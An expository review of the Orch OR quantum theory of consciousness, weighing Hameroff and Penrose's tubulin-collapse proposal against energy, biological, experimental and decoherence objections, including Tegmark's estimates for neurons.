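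A faster collapse doesn't make isolation easier if disturbances strike tubulins independently. The superposition has to last only a ten-millionth of a second, but it has to include 250,000 times as many tubulins. In a superposition of two collective states, a disturbance that reveals the state of any one tubulin destroys the coherence of all of them, so $N$ tubulins lose coherence $N$ times as fast as one does. In both the fast and slow versions, a single tubulin must therefore go undisturbed for about $N\times t$ on average, which is $5\times10^8$ seconds, or sixteen years.

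Nearby water could also be a problem for the theory. If the two tubulin states push the water into two different arrangements, it becomes part of the superposition and its mass counts towards the threshold, so the collapse comes sooner. Because the water moves at random, the outcome is also random, which rules out Penrose's non-computable choice. The 20 billion tubulins needed for a 25-millisecond collapse weigh about four billionths of a gram. A cube of water 15 micrometres on a side, roughly the size of a cell, weighs the same and would contribute about as much to the threshold if its nuclei shifted by their own width.

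### Why the theory changed

In Hameroff and Penrose's 1996 version of the theory, each tubulin changes shape. An electron moves between the two halves of the dimer, the protein bends with it, and its mass shifts by about 0.2 nanometres. Hameroff and Penrose calculated in three ways how many tubulins a collapse in 500 milliseconds would require. Treating the halves of the dimer as smooth spheres gave $6\times10^{13}$ tubulins, treating the dimer as separate protons and neutrons gave $5\times10^9$, and treating it as carbon nuclei gave $10^9$. They adopted the last figure because the arrangement with the most energy collapses first.

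Laura McKemmish and colleagues objected in 2009 that such shape changes require too much energy. The only known way to drive them is for tubulin to split a molecule of GTP, one of the cell's fuels, which releases about $8\times10^{-20}$ joules. In the 1996 theory, tubulins switch every nanosecond or faster. At one switch per nanosecond, a neuron with ten million tubulins would use nearly a milliwatt. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, or a fifth of a billionth of a watt per neuron, so the switching would take about four million times the power available. Even if only one tubulin in a hundred switched, the neuron would overheat.

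Hameroff and Penrose conceded the point, saying that their early illustrations had been unintentionally misleading. Their present version needs no bending, because the two states differ in where the electrons are or in the direction of their spin, and the nuclei move only a few femtometres. McKemmish and colleagues also pointed out that the electrons in a single carbon ring already spread evenly around it, so the ring has no two sides to switch between. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, but replied that their switch had always involved two or more rings.

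The distance the mass shifts is now about 80,000 times smaller than in 1996, yet the number of tubulins is the same, because almost all the gravitational energy comes from separating each nucleus from its own copy. Moving the copies further apart adds little. At 2.5 femtometres the copies still overlap, and the 1996 paper's formula for overlapping spheres gives about a third of the energy used in the count, which is a small error in estimates this rough. The count is far more sensitive to the size of the nuclei, since it treats them as sharply defined balls.

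The other change was in speed. The early theory had about 40 collapses a second, each of them a conscious moment, so a superposition had to survive for 25 milliseconds, far longer than Tegmark's estimates allow. The early theory also had trouble matching the fairly regular rhythm of gamma waves. Since the collapse time is only an average, collapses should come at irregular intervals, like the clicks of a Geiger counter.

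In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose turned to electrical resonances that a group led by Anirban Bandyopadhyay had reported in single microtubules, at frequencies from thousands to billions of cycles a second. They proposed that collapses happen at such rates and that the slower rhythm is a beat, like the throbbing that two slightly mistuned piano strings produce. A quantum state of energy $E$ oscillates at the frequency $E/h$, where $h$ is Planck's constant. A superposition of two energies gives

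$$e^{ia}+e^{ib}=2\,e^{i(a+b)/2}\cos\frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad f_{\text{beat}}=\frac{|E_1-E_2|}{h}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the phases of the two states. The exponential on the right is the fast oscillation and the cosine is the slow throb. If the two frequencies are 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, the beat is at 40 cycles a second.

This needs a new collapse rule. Under the old one, a superposition collapses into one of two positions, which would produce no rhythm. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that it collapses instead into an ordinary oscillation at the beat frequency, with only the timing random. They describe the proposal as tentative, and its numbers don't fit together well. The derivation assumes that the superposition lasts much longer than one fast cycle, but at 10 megahertz a cycle takes $10^{-7}$ seconds, ten times the $10^{-8}$ seconds they mention.

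It is also no longer clear what a conscious moment is. A collapse every $10^{-7}$ seconds means 250,000 collapses in each 25-millisecond beat. If every collapse is a moment of experience, people have ten million of them a second. If the beat is the moment, this contradicts the theory's central claim that experience coincides with collapse. Hameroff and Penrose compare the many superpositions to violinists playing the same note out of step with one another, but the comparison doesn't explain how groups of neurons in distant parts of the brain keep in step, as they do in gamma synchrony.

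### Objections from biology

Almost every cell with a nucleus contains microtubules, including skin and liver cells, so Hameroff and Penrose have to explain why only some microtubules produce consciousness. They cite differences in arrangement and stability. Dividing cells take their microtubules apart and rebuild them. In a neuron's axon, the fibre that carries its output, microtubules are long and all point the same way. Those in dendrites and cell bodies are short, point both ways, and form cross-linked networks, with protein caps that stop them from coming apart. These differences are real, and stable networks could plausibly store information for longer. But the theory requires the differences to affect quantum coherence, and Hameroff and Penrose give no measurement showing that they do.

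The tubulin count would also allow consciousness in organisms without brains. Hameroff and Penrose note that *Actinosphaerium*, a single-celled organism, has more than a billion tubulins, enough for a collapse in half a second if all of them took part. They don't see this as a problem, and speculate that animals with about 300 neurons, the first able to collapse a superposition in under a minute, set off the burst of animal evolution 540 million years ago.

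In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that patients stay conscious while taking colchicine, a gout drug that stops microtubules from re-forming. Penrose and Hameroff replied that the drug doesn't cross from the blood into the brain, that neurons don't keep rebuilding their microtubules anyway, and that animals suffer severe cognitive impairment when researchers infuse colchicine directly into the brain. The first point answers the objection about gout patients. The other two seem to conflict, since a drug that blocks rebuilding should do little harm to cells that don't rebuild. The impairment in animals does show that neurons need their microtubules, but neurons also use them for transport, so losing them would impair the brain whether or not they were quantum computers.

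A more specific dispute concerns the lattice. Each tubulin dimer has an alpha half and a beta half. In the A lattice, alpha halves sit beside beta halves in the next column, and the dimers form unbroken spirals around the tube. In the B lattice, alpha sits beside alpha and beta beside beta, except along a seam. The A lattice suits Orch OR better because its spirals provide paths for the electron states. In 1998 Hameroff predicted that microtubules in the dendrites of the cortex would be mostly type A, but microtubules from mouse brains were later found to be mostly type B.

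Hameroff and Penrose answer that many of the mouse microtubules have several seams, so that part of the lattice is type A, and they cite preliminary evidence that microtubules can switch between types A and B. They also suggest that type A may be rare and short-lived, or that type B may work less efficiently. Each of these replies is possible, but together they mean that almost no measurement of the lattice could count against the theory. The rarer the suitable patches are, the more neurons must also take part to reach the threshold. Adams and Petruccione think that the decoherence argument may now be a weaker objection to Orch OR than other contrary evidence.

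The theory also needs a mechanism to synchronise the tubulins. The 1996 paper relied on a proposal by the physicist Herbert Fröhlich that electrically polarised molecules in a cell, if supplied with enough energy, settle into a single collective vibration. In 2009 Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues simulated a row of tubulins and found only a weak form of this effect, which classical physics can explain. Hameroff and Penrose objected that a microtubule is a tube, not a row, and that a simulation of a two-dimensional lattice had found resonances at the places where other proteins attach. They consider the measured resonances more important than either simulation. But a wine glass also responds most strongly at certain frequencies, so resonances alone do not show that the vibration is in a quantum superposition.

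Finally, the superposition must pass from neuron to neuron, since no single neuron contains enough tubulins for a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds. Most neurons communicate by releasing chemicals across a gap, but Hameroff and Penrose propose that entanglement and tunnelling carry the quantum state through gap junctions, small channels that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells. Gap junctions do help neurons fire in rhythm, but an electric current through the channels explains this. The channels are also only about 1.5 nanometres wide, far too narrow for a microtubule to pass through. In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose listed tunnelling through gap junctions as untested and suggested that microtubules might become entangled at a distance without them. In 2025, Sergi and colleagues still described entanglement between neurons as unproven.

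### Does gravity cause collapse?

Hameroff and Penrose describe a direct test of the collapse rule. An experimenter would hold a crystal a hundredth of a millimetre across in a superposition of two positions, about a nuclear width apart, for seconds or minutes. The rule would pass the test if the superposition ended at the predicted time and nothing in the surroundings had caused it to end. They said in 2014 that such experiments were still years away.

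The collapse rule can also be tested indirectly. By itself it gives only a collapse time, but Lajos Diósi's closely related theory adds an equation for how the collapse proceeds, in which particles receive slight random kicks. Electric charges radiate when kicked, so ordinary matter should glow faintly in X-rays and gamma rays. The brightness is proportional to $1/R_0^3$, where $R_0$ is the length over which each particle's mass is smeared out. Diósi's theory leaves $R_0$ adjustable, but Penrose's approach sets it equal to the spread of the nucleus's quantum state, which is about $0.05\times10^{-10}$ metres for nuclei in a cold germanium crystal.

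In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues published in *Nature Physics* a search for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. For about two months they recorded the photons reaching a germanium detector and compared them with those expected from the apparatus's known radioactivity. They found no sign of extra radiation, so $R_0$ must be at least $0.54\times10^{-10}$ metres. That is about ten times the value Penrose's approach gives. At his value the crystal would have emitted over a thousand times more radiation than the measured limit, so the result rules out the version with no adjustable length. The Majorana Demonstrator, an experiment in the United States, raised the minimum length nearly tenfold in 2022, and in 2025 the XENONnT team, which runs a dark-matter detector at Gran Sasso, reported a further fivefold improvement.

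Penrose told *Science* in 2020 that he had never liked the random kicks, because they could make a system gain or lose energy, and that his newer model predicts neither heating nor radiation. This is a legitimate reply, since $t\approx\hbar/E_G$ does not imply kicks. But it also means that detectors like those at Gran Sasso cannot test his version, so the remaining test is the direct one on a heavy object.

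Orch OR fares worse than gravitational collapse itself. Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and members of the Gran Sasso team re-examined the theory in 2022 using the new limit, and found it highly implausible in every case they analysed, provided that it rests on the simplest form of gravitational collapse. The tubulin counts show how large the problem is. If a nucleus is smeared over a radius $a$ and shifts by a much smaller distance $r$, the 1996 formula for overlapping spheres reduces to

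$$E \approx \frac{Gm^2r^2}{2a^3}$$

With $r$ at 2.5 femtometres and $a$ at the Gran Sasso limit, the energy per nucleus is about twenty trillion times smaller than Hameroff and Penrose assumed. A collapse in 25 milliseconds would then need about $4\times10^{23}$ tubulins, but by their own figures the whole brain has about $10^{20}$.

Penrose's reply about radiation does not solve this problem. If carbon nuclei in a protein are spread over the $0.05\times10^{-10}$ metres that his approach gives for germanium, collapse would still require about $3\times10^{20}$ tubulins by the same formula, more than the brain contains. A collapse in $10^{-7}$ seconds would need 250,000 times as many. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledged in 2014 that they were very uncertain how smeared out the nuclei are, but they used the sharp value in their counts. A shift of 0.2 nanometres, as in the 1996 theory, would reduce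 the number to around $4\times10^{13}$ tubulins, which a brain could supply. But a shift that large means that the protein changes shape, and Hameroff and Penrose gave up shape changes because of the heat they would produce.

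## Is the brain simply too warm for quantum effects?

An energy far below the thermal energy $kT$ doesn't rule out a quantum effect, although the comparison looks very bad for Orch OR. Under Penrose's rule, a superposition that collapses after 25 milliseconds has a gravitational energy of $\hbar/t$, about $4\times10^{-33}$ joules. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, $kT$ is about $4.3\times10^{-21}$ joules, about a trillion times more. But hospital MRI scanners detect nuclear spins in warm, living brains, and the energies of those spins are roughly 100,000 times below $kT$.

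The effects proposed for the brain differ enormously in energy. The table compares four of them with $kT$. The vibration is one reported in a protein from cow's blood, and tryptophan is an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light most strongly at about 280 nanometres.

| Effect | Energy (joules) | Compared with $kT$ |
|---|---|---|
| Orch OR collapse after 25 milliseconds | $4\times10^{-33}$ | $10^{12}$ times smaller |
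| Phosphorus nuclear spin in the Earth's magnetic field | $6\times10^{-31}$ | about $10^{10}$ times smaller |
| Protein vibration at 0.314 terahertz | $2\times10^{-22}$ | about 20 times smaller |
| Ultraviolet excitation of tryptophan | $7\times10^{-19}$ | about 170 times larger |

For the lower three rows, the comparison shows how heat alone would fill the available states. Heat practically never excites tryptophan. It keeps about 20 quanta, or steps of energy, in the protein vibration at all times. It leaves the phosphorus spins almost perfectly random, with only one more nucleus in the lower state than in the upper in a sample of 15 billion. The top row is different because Penrose's energy is an uncertainty that sets a collapse time, not a step between two levels that collisions could push a molecule across. The ratio does not give the time that a superposition would last in any of the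 four cases.

### The strength of the coupling

In a superposition of two states whose energies differ by $\Delta E$, the phase between them advances at the rate $\Delta E/\hbar$. A steady advance does no harm. The trouble starts when the surroundings shift the energy difference at random by some amount $\delta E$, because after a time $t$ the phase is off by an unknown $\delta E\,t/\hbar$. The error reaches one radian, and the coherence is mostly gone, after

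$$t \approx \frac{\hbar}{\delta E}$$

If the surroundings can shift the energy by the full $kT$, this time is $\hbar/kT$, about 25 femtoseconds ($2.5\times10^{-14}$ seconds). But the size of the shift, $\delta E$, depends on how strongly the system is coupled to its surroundings, and for some systems it is very small.

A hydrogen nucleus in water is one of these. The main disturbance is the magnetic field of the other hydrogen nucleus in the same molecule, which shifts its energy by a few billionths of $kT$. If the molecule stayed still, this would scramble the phase in about five microseconds. But the molecule rotates every few trillionths of a second, so the shifts keep changing sign and mostly cancel, and the coherence lasts for seconds. In brain tissue, where proteins and membranes hinder the water's movement, it lasts around a tenth of a second.

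A large energy gap between two states doesn't guarantee long-lived coherence either. In *Quantum coherent dynamics in allophycocyanin trimer complex*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fired ultrashort laser pulses at a light-harvesting protein from blue-green algae. The light puts each pigment molecule into a superposition of its ground state and an excited state more than 70 times $kT$ above it. At room temperature this superposition lost its coherence in about 20 femtoseconds. Cooling the protein to 10 kelvin lengthened one of the two measured times to 40 femtoseconds and left the other at 22, although such estimates are only approximate at that temperature.

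In *Quantum biology revisited*, Cao, Cogdell and colleagues (2020) derive a formula for superpositions of two excited states in such proteins. Apart from losses through the excited states' own decay, the coherence shrinks as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\kappa\,E_\lambda\,kT\,t^2}{\hbar^2}\right)$$

$E_\lambda$ measures how strongly a pigment's energy responds to movements of the protein and water around it, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 2 that depends on how the two excitations spread over the pigments. The formula doesn't include the excitation's own energy. It depends on the product of $E_\lambda$ and the absolute temperature, so halving either protects the coherence equally well. *Quantum coherent energy transport in the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex at low temperature* (Duan, Jha and colleagues, 2022) cites simulations that put $E_\lambda$ a little below $kT$ for a bacterial light-harvesting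 protein. With $\kappa=2$, the formula then gives about 20 femtoseconds.

However, spins that hardly interact with their surroundings are also hard to put into a useful state, and heat alone leaves them random. An MRI scanner overcomes this with a strong magnet, a radio pulse and an enormous number of nuclei. The brain has no such magnet or radio pulse, so Fisher's hypothesis needs both a chemical reaction to prepare the phosphorus nuclei and Posner molecules (clusters of calcium phosphate) to protect them.

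### Fröhlich's pumped vibrations

The energy-scale argument also assumes thermal equilibrium, but a living cell is not in equilibrium because it keeps burning fuel. Fröhlich built his proposal on this. He (1988) traced the idea to about 1938, when a friend told him that cell membranes maintain a voltage of about 100 millivolts. Because the membranes are so thin, this voltage creates an electric field of 100,000 volts per centimetre. He expected electrically polarised molecules in such a field to vibrate at $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ cycles a second.

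In 1968 he worked out what might happen if metabolism kept feeding energy into many such vibrations while the surrounding water carried it away. The water also allows the vibrations to exchange energy. A quantum can pass from a faster vibration to a slower one, with the water absorbing the difference, and the more quanta a vibration already holds, the faster it gains others. Above a critical rate of supply, energy should pile up in the slowest vibration. Zhang, Agarwal and Scully (2018), in *Quantum fluctuations in Fröhlich condensate of molecular vibrations driven far from equilibrium*, express this in an equation for the number $n$ of quanta in that vibration:

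$$\frac{dn}{dt} = a\,(r-r_c)\,n - \chi n^2 + b\,(r+\phi\bar n)$$

Here $r$ is the rate of pumping, $r_c$ the critical rate, $\chi$ the rate at which vibrations exchange energy, $\phi$ the rate at which they lose energy to water, $\bar n$ the number of quanta that heat alone would supply, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Below the critical rate, the first term is negative and $n$ stays modest. Above it, $n$ grows until the second term stops the growth. The number of photons in a laser follows an equation of the same form, and lasers work at room temperature.

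The 1996 version of Orch OR relied on this mechanism. Besides simulating a row of tubulins, Reimers and colleagues published a general analysis of the mechanism in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2009, which the news article *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009) summarises. They distinguished weak, strong and coherent regimes. In the weak and strong regimes, the pumping redistributes the energy among the vibrations, which might affect chemical reactions, but the vibrations do not move coherently. Orch OR needs the coherent regime, the only one in which all the vibrational energy occupies a single quantum state. The researchers calculated that reaching this regime can take temperatures of up to 100 million kelvin and that the coherence would last less than one vibration.

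Salari, Tuszynski and colleagues (2010), in *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems*, raised two mathematical objections. They pointed out that Reimers and colleagues had replaced a function of temperature with a constant, which makes the rate of energy loss infinite at absolute zero, and argued that the formula for the protein's "effective temperature" contradicts itself in the same limit. Neither objection seems to matter much at body temperature (310 kelvin), because the function is constant at a fixed temperature and the alleged contradiction arises only if the protein stays warm while its surroundings cool to absolute zero.

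In later calculations, the pumped state could also form at ordinary temperatures, but this gives no more reason to think it is quantum. In *Hamiltonian Model for Energy Condensation in Classical Systems*, Preto, Calandrini and colleagues (2025) used purely classical equations to simulate nine vibrations of a protein connected to surroundings at 300 kelvin and an energy source at 3,000 kelvin. The energy gathered in the slowest vibration. The resulting state is weak by the measure Reimers and colleagues used, though Preto and colleagues argue that it holds enough energy to help a protein change shape. It appeared under only two of the five kinds of coupling they list between the protein and its surroundings.

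Zhang and colleagues used full quantum theory to calculate that pumping could lengthen the coherence of such a vibration about fifteenfold at room temperature, to roughly 3 nanoseconds. Distinctly quantum statistics would require pumping so strong that it might knock electrons off the molecule. They thought microtubules were unlikely to show the effect at all, because the relevant vibrations are slower and would need much more power.

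The power needed is a problem even for a small protein. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20 trillionths of a watt to put half of the quanta into the slowest vibration of a single molecule of bovine serum albumin, a protein from cow's blood. A neuron's entire energy supply, 200 trillionths of a watt, would support about ten such molecules, or about 400 at the critical rate. Hameroff and Penrose's smallest estimate is ten million tubulins per neuron.

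Experimenters have seen signs of something like Fröhlich's effect. *Terahertz radiation induces non-thermal structural changes associated with Fröhlich condensation* (2015) reports that terahertz radiation changed the structure of protein crystals in a way that heating does not explain. In 2018, two groups attached fluorescent dyes to bovine serum albumin in water and pumped it with light. In *Examining the origins of observed terahertz modes* (2022), Azizi, Gori and colleagues describe the resulting absorption peak at 0.314 terahertz, which vanished when the experimenters removed the dyes or stopped the pumping. Azizi and colleagues estimate from the width of the peak that the vibration stays coherent for 16 to 30 picoseconds, about a hundredth of the time Zhang and colleagues had predicted. However, *The protein dynamical transition is independent of hydration* (2023) reports terahertz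 measurements on four biological molecules that showed no such peak.

Even if all the positive results hold up, they would be evidence for many atoms vibrating in step, which is not what Orch OR requires. As Cao and colleagues point out, classical waves and pendulums can also be coherent in this sense. Laser light is much like an ordinary wave with a very steady rhythm, which the pump maintains by constantly replacing lost photons. Orch OR needs microtubules to be in two different arrangements at once. Pumping more energy into one arrangement would not protect that superposition, and it might even make the two arrangements' effects on their surroundings easier to distinguish.

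### What warm biology can show

Defenders of quantum theories of consciousness often point to other living things that seem to use quantum effects. They argue that physicists were wrong to think warm, wet cells could not do this, and may be wrong about the brain as well. Salari and colleagues, for instance, call the efficiency of photosynthesis an excellent example. The strength of the argument depends on how closely the examples resemble the quantum effects the theories require.

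The least disputed quantum effect in living things occurs in enzymes, some of which move hydrogen from one molecule to another by tunnelling. Soybean lipoxygenase moves ordinary hydrogen about 80 times faster than deuterium, whose nucleus weighs twice as much. The difference would be smaller if the particles were classical and had to climb over a barrier. But the nucleus moves less than a tenth of a nanometre, and the enzyme does not have to keep it in a superposition afterwards. Tunnelling of this sort shows that a quantum effect can alter a reaction at body temperature, but it is not a precedent for a lasting quantum state.

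The magnetic compass of birds is a better precedent, if the leading hypothesis is right. Light striking a protein in the eye creates two molecules that each have one unpaired electron, and the spins of the two electrons start out entangled. The Earth's magnetic field changes how the joint spin state evolves, which affects the chemical products. The energy of an electron spin in that field is nearly five million times smaller than $kT$, so the compass would seem impossible if we compared only the energies. It could work because light prepares the pair far from equilibrium and the spins are weakly coupled to their surroundings. Chemists have confirmed in the laboratory that magnetic fields influence reactions of this type. The evidence in birds is largely behavioural, and the mechanism requires the two electrons to stay coherent for about a microsecond.

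Photosynthesis was for years the favourite example of quantum effects in living things, but the evidence for it has weakened the most. In 2007, researchers reported oscillating signals that lasted more than 600 femtoseconds at 77 kelvin in the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex, a protein that passes light energy between pigments in green sulfur bacteria. They took the signals for a long-lived superposition of electronic excitations, which would let the energy travel like a wave. Cao and colleagues reviewed three later sets of experiments on the same protein and concluded that the long-lived signals came mainly from vibrating molecules. In one set, genetic changes to the protein altered the gaps between its excited states. A superposition of these states should then have oscillated at a different frequency, but the frequency hardly changed. In another set, at room temperature, electronic coherence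 lasted no more than 60 femtoseconds.

Energy transfer in this protein takes picoseconds at room temperature, so the electronic coherence is gone long before it could guide the energy. Duan and colleagues found that the coherence and transfer times become comparable only near 20 kelvin. Not everybody accepted the new interpretation. *Quantum phase synchronization via exciton-vibrational energy dissipation sustains long-lived coherence* attributes long-lived signals in the algal protein to a combined state of excitation and vibration, protected by the pairing of pigments. Chen and colleagues tested the algal protein in 2026 and saw similar oscillations in its separated subunits, where the pigments are too far apart to protect one another in this way. They found that energy transfer took 344 femtoseconds, about seventeen times as long as the electronic coherence lasted.

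Quantum physics still matters in photosynthesis, since an excitation typically spreads over several pigments at once. Cao and colleagues found that energy flows reliably toward lower-energy states only if the calculation treats the surrounding vibrations as quantum. But the protein depends on losing energy to its surroundings, and by their analysis the correlations that could protect coherence would slow the transfer down. Defenders of quantum consciousness have drawn the opposite lesson from photosynthesis.

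| Case | What has to stay coherent | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme tunnelling | One hydrogen nucleus, over less than 0.1 nanometres | No lasting coherence needed |
| Light harvesting at room temperature | One excitation, over a few pigments | 20 to 60 femtoseconds |
| Pumped protein vibration | The atoms of one protein, 14 nanometres long | 16 to 30 picoseconds |
| Bird compass (hypothesis) | Two electron spins, about 2 nanometres apart | About a microsecond |
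| Orch OR, fast version | $5\times10^{15}$ tubulins in billions of neurons | 0.1 microseconds |
| Orch OR, slow version | $2\times10^{10}$ tubulins in thousands of neurons | 25 milliseconds |

The bird compass would stay coherent long enough for the fast version of Orch OR, but it involves only two particles, and the theory needs thousands of trillions of proteins. Light harvesting falls short of what the slow version needs by a factor of at least 400 billion in coherence time alone. Cao and colleagues mention coherent superpositions of nuclear spins on molecules micrometres or even millimetres apart in a solution, so distance is not always an obstacle. But these are spins, as in the bird compass, and their weak coupling makes this possible.

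Orch OR can't easily gain that advantage. In the version where electrons shift from side to side, the two states of a tubulin have different electric fields, to which water molecules and ions respond strongly. States that differ in the electrons' spin would couple to the surroundings much more weakly, but flipping a spin presumably moves the atomic nuclei far less than shifting a charge does. Using spin states would therefore reduce both the disturbance from the water and the gravitational energy that is supposed to end the superposition.

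## How fast does the brain's environment destroy a quantum superposition?

In *Physical Review E* in 2000, Tegmark estimated that a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would lose its coherence in about $10^{-20}$ seconds. He estimated that an electrical signal in a superposition of two places along a microtubule would lose it in about $10^{-13}$ seconds. Both times are millions of times shorter than the time the neuron takes to fire or the signal takes to travel along the microtubule.

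Before Tegmark calculated how long superpositions of this size last in the brain, the physicists H. Dieter Zeh, Wojciech Zurek, Stephen Hawking and Klaus Hepp had conjectured that the brain's surroundings quickly destroy them, though Stapp had argued that the surroundings hardly matter for some neural processes. Zurek, in *Decoherence and the Transition from Quantum to Classical*, reasoned that a neuron's voltage and chemical concentrations are large-scale quantities that constantly lose energy to their surroundings, so any superposition of them would vanish before anyone could become conscious of it. Wigner had once linked consciousness to collapse, but according to Tegmark he gave up the idea after learning of Zeh's 1970 paper, the first on decoherence.

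### Friction and decoherence

Tegmark classifies a system by its dynamical timescale $\tau_{\text{dyn}}$, its decoherence time $\tau_{\text{dec}}$, and its dissipation time $\tau_{\text{diss}}$, the time friction takes to remove half of the system's excess energy.

| Relation between the times | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| $\tau_{\text{dyn}} \ll \tau_{\text{dec}}$ | Quantum: superpositions last long enough to affect what the system does |
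| $\tau_{\text{dec}} \ll \tau_{\text{dyn}} \lesssim \tau_{\text{diss}}$ | Classical |
| $\tau_{\text{dyn}} \gg \tau_{\text{diss}}$ | Hardly an independent system, because the surroundings overwhelm its own forces |

A pendulum swinging in air is classical in this sense. Air molecules reveal its position almost at once, but it swings many times before friction stops it.

The gap between decoherence and friction grows with mass. For Tegmark's grain in water, one collision can reveal the position, but friction needs roughly $M/m$ collisions, where $M$ is the mass of the grain and $m$ that of a water molecule. If $\tau_{\text{coll}}$ is the time between collisions, then

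$$\tau_{\text{diss}} \sim \tau_{\text{coll}}\,\frac{M}{m}, \qquad \tau_{\text{dec}} \sim \tau_{\text{coll}}$$

$M/m$ is about 30 billion for a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across, but close to 1 for a single ion. The two times are therefore similar for the ion, and there is no range in which it behaves classically.

Zurek's version of the comparison includes the distance $\Delta x$ between the superposed positions:

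$$\tau_{\text{dec}} \approx \tau_{\text{diss}}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\Delta x}\right)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\hbar}{\sqrt{2MkT}}$$

For one gram at room temperature, superposed over a centimetre, the ratio of the decoherence time to the time friction takes to slow the object is about $10^{-40}$. Even if friction took as long as the age of the universe, coherence would be gone in $10^{-23}$ seconds. These ratios are rough because, as *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical* points out, the assumptions behind the formula often fail, and the decoherence rate may stop growing at large separations. Tegmark avoids this problem in the neuron calculation by counting collisions directly.

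He suspects that people who thought parts of the brain were isolated enough for large-scale quantum behaviour had mistaken a slow loss of energy for a slow loss of coherence.

Experiments support the theory behind these estimates. In the 1990s Michel Brune, Serge Haroche and colleagues in Paris put microwave fields into superpositions and watched the coherence disappear as the theory predicts. Other physicists have seen interference in molecules of 70 carbon atoms. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* attributes the fading of interference stripes to decoherence, which experimenters can control and measure. It is still uncertain how well Tegmark's simple models describe a cell.

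### A neuron that fires and rests

Pumps in a resting neuron's membrane keep the inside about 0.07 volts below the outside. When the neuron fires, channels open, sodium ions rush in, and the inside rises to about 0.03 volts above the outside. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, all these ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside it.

To count the ions, Tegmark treats the membrane as two charged sheets a distance $h$ apart. The charge on each square metre is $\epsilon_0 U/h$, where $U$ is the voltage and $\epsilon_0$ a constant of electricity. An insulating layer, myelin, covers most of the axon, so ions can cross only a fraction $f$ of its surface. For an axon of length $L$ and diameter $d$, the number of ions is

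$$N = \frac{\pi d L f\,\epsilon_0\,(U_1-U_0)}{q\,h}$$

Here $q$ is the charge of one ion, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ are the voltages before and during firing. With $d$ at 10 micrometres, $L$ at 10 centimetres, $f$ at one thousandth and $h$ at 8 nanometres, the exposed area is $3.1\times10^{-9}$ square metres. The charge that crosses it is $3.5\times10^{-13}$ coulombs, or about two million ions, which Tegmark rounds to $10^6$. A real membrane stores several times more charge than an empty gap at the same voltage, so the true number is probably higher.

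He then considers three ways in which the surroundings could reveal which side of the membrane the ions are on.

**Collisions with other ions.** Scattering multiplies the coherence between two positions of an ion, a distance $s$ apart, by

$$f(s,t) = \exp\left[-\Lambda t\left(1-e^{-s^2/2\lambda^2}\right)\right]$$

This uses a result that Tegmark (1993), in *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering*, derived for isolated particles. $\Lambda$ is the number of collisions per second, and $\lambda$ is now the quantum wavelength of the particle that strikes. A collision reveals an ion's position only to within about $\lambda$, so superpositions of positions much closer together than $\lambda$ lose coherence slowly. At body temperature $\lambda$ is about 0.03 nanometres, far less than the 8 nanometres between the two positions. The inner exponential is therefore practically zero, and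 one collision is enough to destroy the superposition.

The collision rate is $\Lambda = n\sigma v$, where $n$ is the number of ions in a cubic metre, $v$ their typical speed and $\sigma$ the target area each one presents. Two ions deflect each other strongly if they come within about $gq^2/kT$, the distance at which their electrical energy equals the thermal energy ($g$ is Coulomb's constant). Tegmark takes the square of this distance as the target area. A collision with any one of the $N$ displaced ions ruins the whole superposition, so

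$$\tau \sim \frac{1}{N n\sigma v} \sim \frac{\sqrt{m(kT)^3}}{N g^2 q^4 n}$$

A single sodium ion collides about once every $1.5\times10^{-14}$ seconds. For a million ions the time is a million times shorter, about $10^{-20}$ seconds.

**Collisions with water.** A water molecule is neutral overall, but its charges are slightly apart. This gives it a dipole moment $p$, equal to one electron charge times 0.0385 nanometres. Its target area is some 1,400 times smaller than an ion's, but there are about 500 water molecules for every ion. The result is almost the same:

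$$\tau \sim \frac{\sqrt{mkT}}{N g q p\, n_{\text{water}}}$$

**Ions that pull without colliding.** An ion near the membrane feels a different electric force depending on which side the sodium ion is on. By itself, that only gives the sodium ion a push and does no harm to coherence. But the nearby ion's own position is slightly uncertain, by some amount $\Delta r$, and the energy difference between the two alternatives depends on exactly where it is. For a neighbour at distance $a$, that energy difference is uncertain by

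$$\delta E \approx \frac{g q^2}{a^3}\,h\,\Delta r$$

The phase becomes unpredictable after about $\hbar/\delta E$. Tegmark gives $\Delta r$ the smallest value that the uncertainty principle allows for a particle in thermal motion, about $\hbar/\sqrt{mkT}$, which makes the estimate cautious. The nearest ion has by far the largest effect because of the factor $a^3$, and it is typically about $n^{-1/3}$ away. For $N$ ions, Tegmark obtains

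$$\tau \sim \frac{\sqrt{mkT}}{N g q^2 n h}$$

Putting the constants into these formulas gives the following times for a million ions.

| Source of decoherence | Time from the formula | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Colliding ions | $1.5\times10^{-20}$ seconds | $10^{-20}$ seconds |
| Colliding water molecules | $4\times10^{-20}$ seconds | $10^{-20}$ seconds |
| Nearby ions | $10^{-19}$ seconds | $10^{-19}$ seconds |

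These values use one ion for every 500 water molecules, a ratio of 0.002. The paper prints the ratio as 0.0002, but the sodium and potassium concentrations it lists imply about 0.002, and the published times fit only the larger ratio.

The figure of $10^{-20}$ seconds expresses a rate and means that the superposition never forms. It can't be the duration of a physical process, because light travels only 3 trillionths of a metre in that time, about a thirtieth of the width of an atom, so no collision could take place. Sodium ions take a fraction of a millisecond to cross the membrane, but a single ion on both sides at once would lose its coherence in about $10^{-14}$ seconds. Tegmark therefore concludes that such superpositions decohere while they are forming.

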